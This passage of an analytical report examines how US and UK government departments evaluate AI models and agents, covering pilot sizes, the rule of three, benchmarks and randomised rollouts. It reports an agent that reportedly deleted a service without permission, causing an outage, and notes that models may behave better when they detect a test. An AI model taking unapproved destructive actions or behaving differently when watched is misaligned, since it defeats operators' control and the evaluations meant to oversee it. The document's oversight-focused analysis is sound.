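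Staff can also build their own agents on GenAI.mil without writing code. They made more than 103,000 in under five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). By mid-April they had used them about 1.1 million times, or about 11 times per agent. Officials pointed to a security authorisation and to a team that evaluates the safety and reliability of AI workflows. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined the platform after months of security testing. These checks cover security and reliability, not whether the work improved. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, claims that users cut many tasks "from months to days". It could support that claim by publishing before-and-after records for a few of those tasks.

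Civilian access in the United States is also wide. FedScoop reported in August that millions of federal employees were using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under government-wide deals. The General Services Administration (GSA) has reached a new agreement with OpenAI that runs for 27 months from October 2026 and charges agencies for what they use, so their costs rise with usage.

The GSA also runs USAi, which it calls an "evaluation suite" for trying out AI models. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were on it by June. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) describes its conversion to a paid service, with the GSA handling purchasing and testing. Such a platform can help an agency choose the model that drafts the best letters, but it can't show whether the office using that model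 resolves more cases.

| Deployment | Reach in 2026 | Evaluation of results |
|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | About 7,800 users by mid-May | Published before release, with no comparison group reported |
| GOV.UK careers agent | Pilot with people aged 16 to 24 | Planned before each stage, no results on the roadmap |
| GenAI.mil | At least 1.7 million users | No outcome evaluation known |
| Commercial models in US civilian agencies | Millions of employees | Platform for testing models, no overall outcome evaluation known |

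### Results that describe an older model

The Department for Work and Pensions ended its Copilot trial in March 2025 and published the results ten months later. The Redbox evaluation took about 18 months to appear. GenAI.mil went from one company's models to three in less than nine months, so an evaluation as slow as either of these would have described an outdated version of the platform.

An AI system's accuracy can change when its model does. GOV.UK Chat's share of inaccurate answers fell from 24% to 10%, so anyone who relied on the first test would have expected more than twice as many errors. The Government Digital Service attributes the improvement partly to its own data scientists and partly to better models, and it designed the system so that it can switch to new ones.

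Newer models can also be worse in some respects. This year's were more powerful but slower, taking 10.7 seconds on average to answer. Users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers. A satisfaction score measured before an upgrade may therefore be too high for the new version, even if its answers are better.

Findings about users, staff and procedures can stay useful for years. For example, several people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records, and a better language model will not remove that need. Error rates and time savings go out of date sooner, so evaluations need to report them with the date and the name of the model.

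### Agents that act before anyone checks

In an ordinary assistant pilot, evaluators usually measure the tool and its user together. Suppose 2% of an assistant's draft letters contain a serious mistake and officials catch 90% of those. Only 0.2% of the letters then reach the public with a serious mistake. If the department lets the same software act as an agent and send the letters without review, the rate rises to 2%, ten times as high. A pilot that examined only the final letters would not reveal the error rate in the drafts.

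Longer tasks add to the problem. If an agent carries out 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets all of them right is

0.99²⁰ = 82%

This estimate assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself. Agents can often recover from a mistake, so the real figure may be higher, but a department has to measure the whole task to find out.

An error can also do damage before anyone reviews the result. According to Breaking Defense, an Amazon agent called Kiro reportedly deleted a software service to rebuild it, without asking permission, and caused a 13-hour outage. One incident does not establish a failure rate, but it does show why a check at the end of a task is a poor substitute for approval before a risky step.

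Human approval becomes harder to sustain as the volume of work grows. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts. Later monitoring is also uncertain, since three of the ten Pentagon project teams that GAO surveyed did not know whether they would continuously monitor their tools.

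Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, works through an invented refund agent that shows the effect of volume. Reviewers can check 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe refunds among those they check. The pilot has 300 cases a day, so they can check them all. At full scale there are 1,644 cases a day, and the share of unsafe refunds they stop falls to

0.85 × 600 / 1,644 = 31%

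In the example, the organisation needs to stop 75% to keep its losses within its limit. The pilot would have looked safe with the same reviewers and software. Srivastava therefore proposes that evidence from a tool that only gives advice should never count towards letting it act alone. The rule is sensible for claims about safety, though an advice-only pilot can still produce useful data if it records every draft before staff correct it.

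### What a clean record can prove

A pilot without a single serious failure sounds reassuring, but it may be far too small. Let *p* be the true chance of a serious failure in each case. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*. For large *n*, the answer is close to

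*p* = 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean cases, the upper limit is 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in 10 million cases. That volume is realistic, since staff were using agents on GenAI.mil about 180,000 times a week in April, which comes to 9.4 million a year.

| Cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million cases |
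|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

These are upper limits, not forecasts. A tool with 1,000 clean cases may never fail. The calculation also rests on four assumptions:

- The cases are independent, so that one person's ten similar questions do not count as ten cases.
- Future cases resemble those in the pilot.
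- The tool, its instructions and its users stay the same.
- Someone notices every failure.

When these assumptions fail, the limit is usually too low. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, the correct limit doubles to 6/*n*. In the GOV.UK Chat pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the tool into giving a harmful or inappropriate answer, and the safeguards blocked them all. The rule gives an upper limit of about 0.6% on the success rate of such attempts. That limit may be too low, because one person may have made many of the attempts and future attackers can try methods that nobody used in the pilots.

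A department can learn more from a small sample by testing the cases where it expects trouble. Suppose serious errors occur only among people with complicated immigration histories, who make up 1% of users. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. If the department instead tests 1,000 such cases and finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3% within that group. That is equivalent to 300 failures in 10 million cases, compared with 30,000 if a random sample of the same size had found none. The gain disappears if the department is wrong about where the errors occur, so it still needs to test some random cases.

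The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers. If a department plants 59 errors among real cases and its reviewers catch all of them, the department can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of errors of that kind.

### Why test scores may not predict real work

Departments that cannot run a large pilot may look to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for agents. They drew up criteria from research on public administration:

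- The tasks form a process in which later steps depend on earlier ones.
- The tasks and data are realistic.
- The tasks occur in the public sector or face the same legal and procedural demands.
- The results include the cost of running the agent.
- The results include a measure of fairness, such as performance for different groups of people.

No benchmark met all the criteria. Cost figures appeared in 20.7% of the papers and fairness measures in 1.9%, while 77.6% reported neither. Only eight benchmarks tested a process specific to the public sector, and they covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security. An agency that wants an AI agent to handle disability claims would find none close to its own work.

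The count of eight is uncertain. A language model sorted the papers, and the researchers labelled a sample of 54 by hand to check it. The model's labels often differed from theirs on which benchmarks tested a process, and it classed fewer papers as relevant to the public sector. The main finding is more secure because only one paper reported both cost and fairness, and the two sets of labels matched much more closely on those measures. Better benchmarks may have appeared since January.

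A benchmark that fails some of the criteria can still be useful. If it leaves out cost, for example, a department can measure that itself in a day. Missing evidence on fairness is harder to make up for, because an agent with a high average score may do much worse for people who write in a second language.

Many benchmarks also test models under artificial conditions. Rystrøm and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which only about 30% of benchmarks used realistic simulators or field-like conditions, and fewer than 20% of studies tested whether differences between systems were statistically significant. A small lead on such a benchmark may therefore be due to chance, and even a real lead may not carry over to actual work in a tax office.

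A department can learn more by testing models on a sample of its own work. Many departments will use AI to grade agents to save money, but AI models tend to favour their own output, so these departments should have experts regrade a random sample.

Conduct is harder to test than skill, because AI models sometimes detect that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. A British national security fund is backing a pilot by the company Conscium that puts agents among simulated colleagues and adversaries before deployment and looks for changes in their behaviour, according to Computing & Business' *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (2026). Such simulations are useful, but a department also needs records of what its agents do in live use.

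### The case for moving faster

Supporters of rapid adoption can point out that most of the disappointing results come from old tools. When the Department for Business and Trade watched staff make slides with Copilot in 2024, the results were inaccurate, but that is weak evidence about a model released two years later. A government that fully evaluates each model before using it will always have either an outdated model or none.

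Delaying AI systems also harms people. Someone who cannot work out whether they qualify for childcare support may miss out on money, and some participants in the GOV.UK Chat pilots said it saved them a call to a department. Existing services also make mistakes, which departments seldom measure. Andrew Mapes, a senior Pentagon AI official, described adoption as a "race" and told a conference that the military could not take five to ten years to introduce something new.

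The argument about old tools is strong where a pilot failed because the software wrote badly or got facts wrong, but weaker where the software worked and the service still did not improve. More accurate dropout warnings, for example, would have changed little in Wisconsin's schools without effective help for the pupils. Departments are also tempted to give better models harder work with less supervision, so the number of serious errors can rise even as the error rate on any given task falls.

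How much is lost by waiting for a trial depends on how long the trial takes and whether the tool works, which the trial is meant to establish. A few months is reasonable for an agent that submits benefit claims, but ten years would be absurd for an office assistant.

### Trials that do not stop the rollout

Departments can introduce a tool and evaluate it at the same time. A trial of the GOV.UK careers agent could work like this:

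1. The government invites young people to sign up and enrols 8,400 of them.
2. A lottery gives half of them the agent immediately and the rest six months later.
3. During those months, the agent prepares applications and bookings, but the user approves each one before it goes out.
4. After six months, evaluators compare how many people in each group are in work, education or training.

If 43% of the first group and 40% of the second are in work, education or training by then, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It is important to randomise only people who sign up. If the government instead invited a random half of all app users and only one in five accepted, the average effect across everyone invited would be a fifth as large, and the trial would need about 25 times as many people.

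If the agent raises the rate by three percentage points, the delay would mean that about 126 people in the second group start work later. If it sends employers poor applications, the delay would spare 4,200 people that harm. Everyone outside the trial would also have to wait, but the government does not plan a national rollout before the end of 2027, and a trial that began in March could produce results before then.

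Departments need a separate routine for testing changes of model. A department can keep a set of real past cases that the supplier has never seen, run the old and new versions on them, and have experts grade the answers without knowing which version produced them. To have a good chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%, it would need about 1,800 answers from each version, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions. It can then give the new version to a random 5% of users before everyone else. A change of model is a better reason to repeat a safety test than the age of the last one. Srivastava suggests ignoring any safety test more than 180 days old, but that limit is arbitrary.

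Where it is ethical, a small, randomly chosen group can remain without the agent after the national launch, as a comparison for each later model.

Safety and benefit should have separate stopping rules. For safety, the department might suspend the agent after any action that a user did not approve, and let it act without approval only after 30,000 independent actions with no serious error, which would put the upper limit on the serious error rate at 1 in 10,000. It should check for such errors every day. It should assess benefits only on fixed dates, because repeated checks produce false successes. If a department tests for a significant benefit at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as it finds one, its chance of declaring a useless tool successful is about 14%, instead of the usual 5%.

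Srivastava goes further and requires an agent to pass separate tests for risk and value, so that a large expected saving cannot make up for a failed safety check. The framework has been tried only on invented data, and its thresholds may be too strict or too loose. A department could adopt the principle now and set its own thresholds, provided it publishes them before the trial begins and gives someone outside the project the power to switch the agent off.
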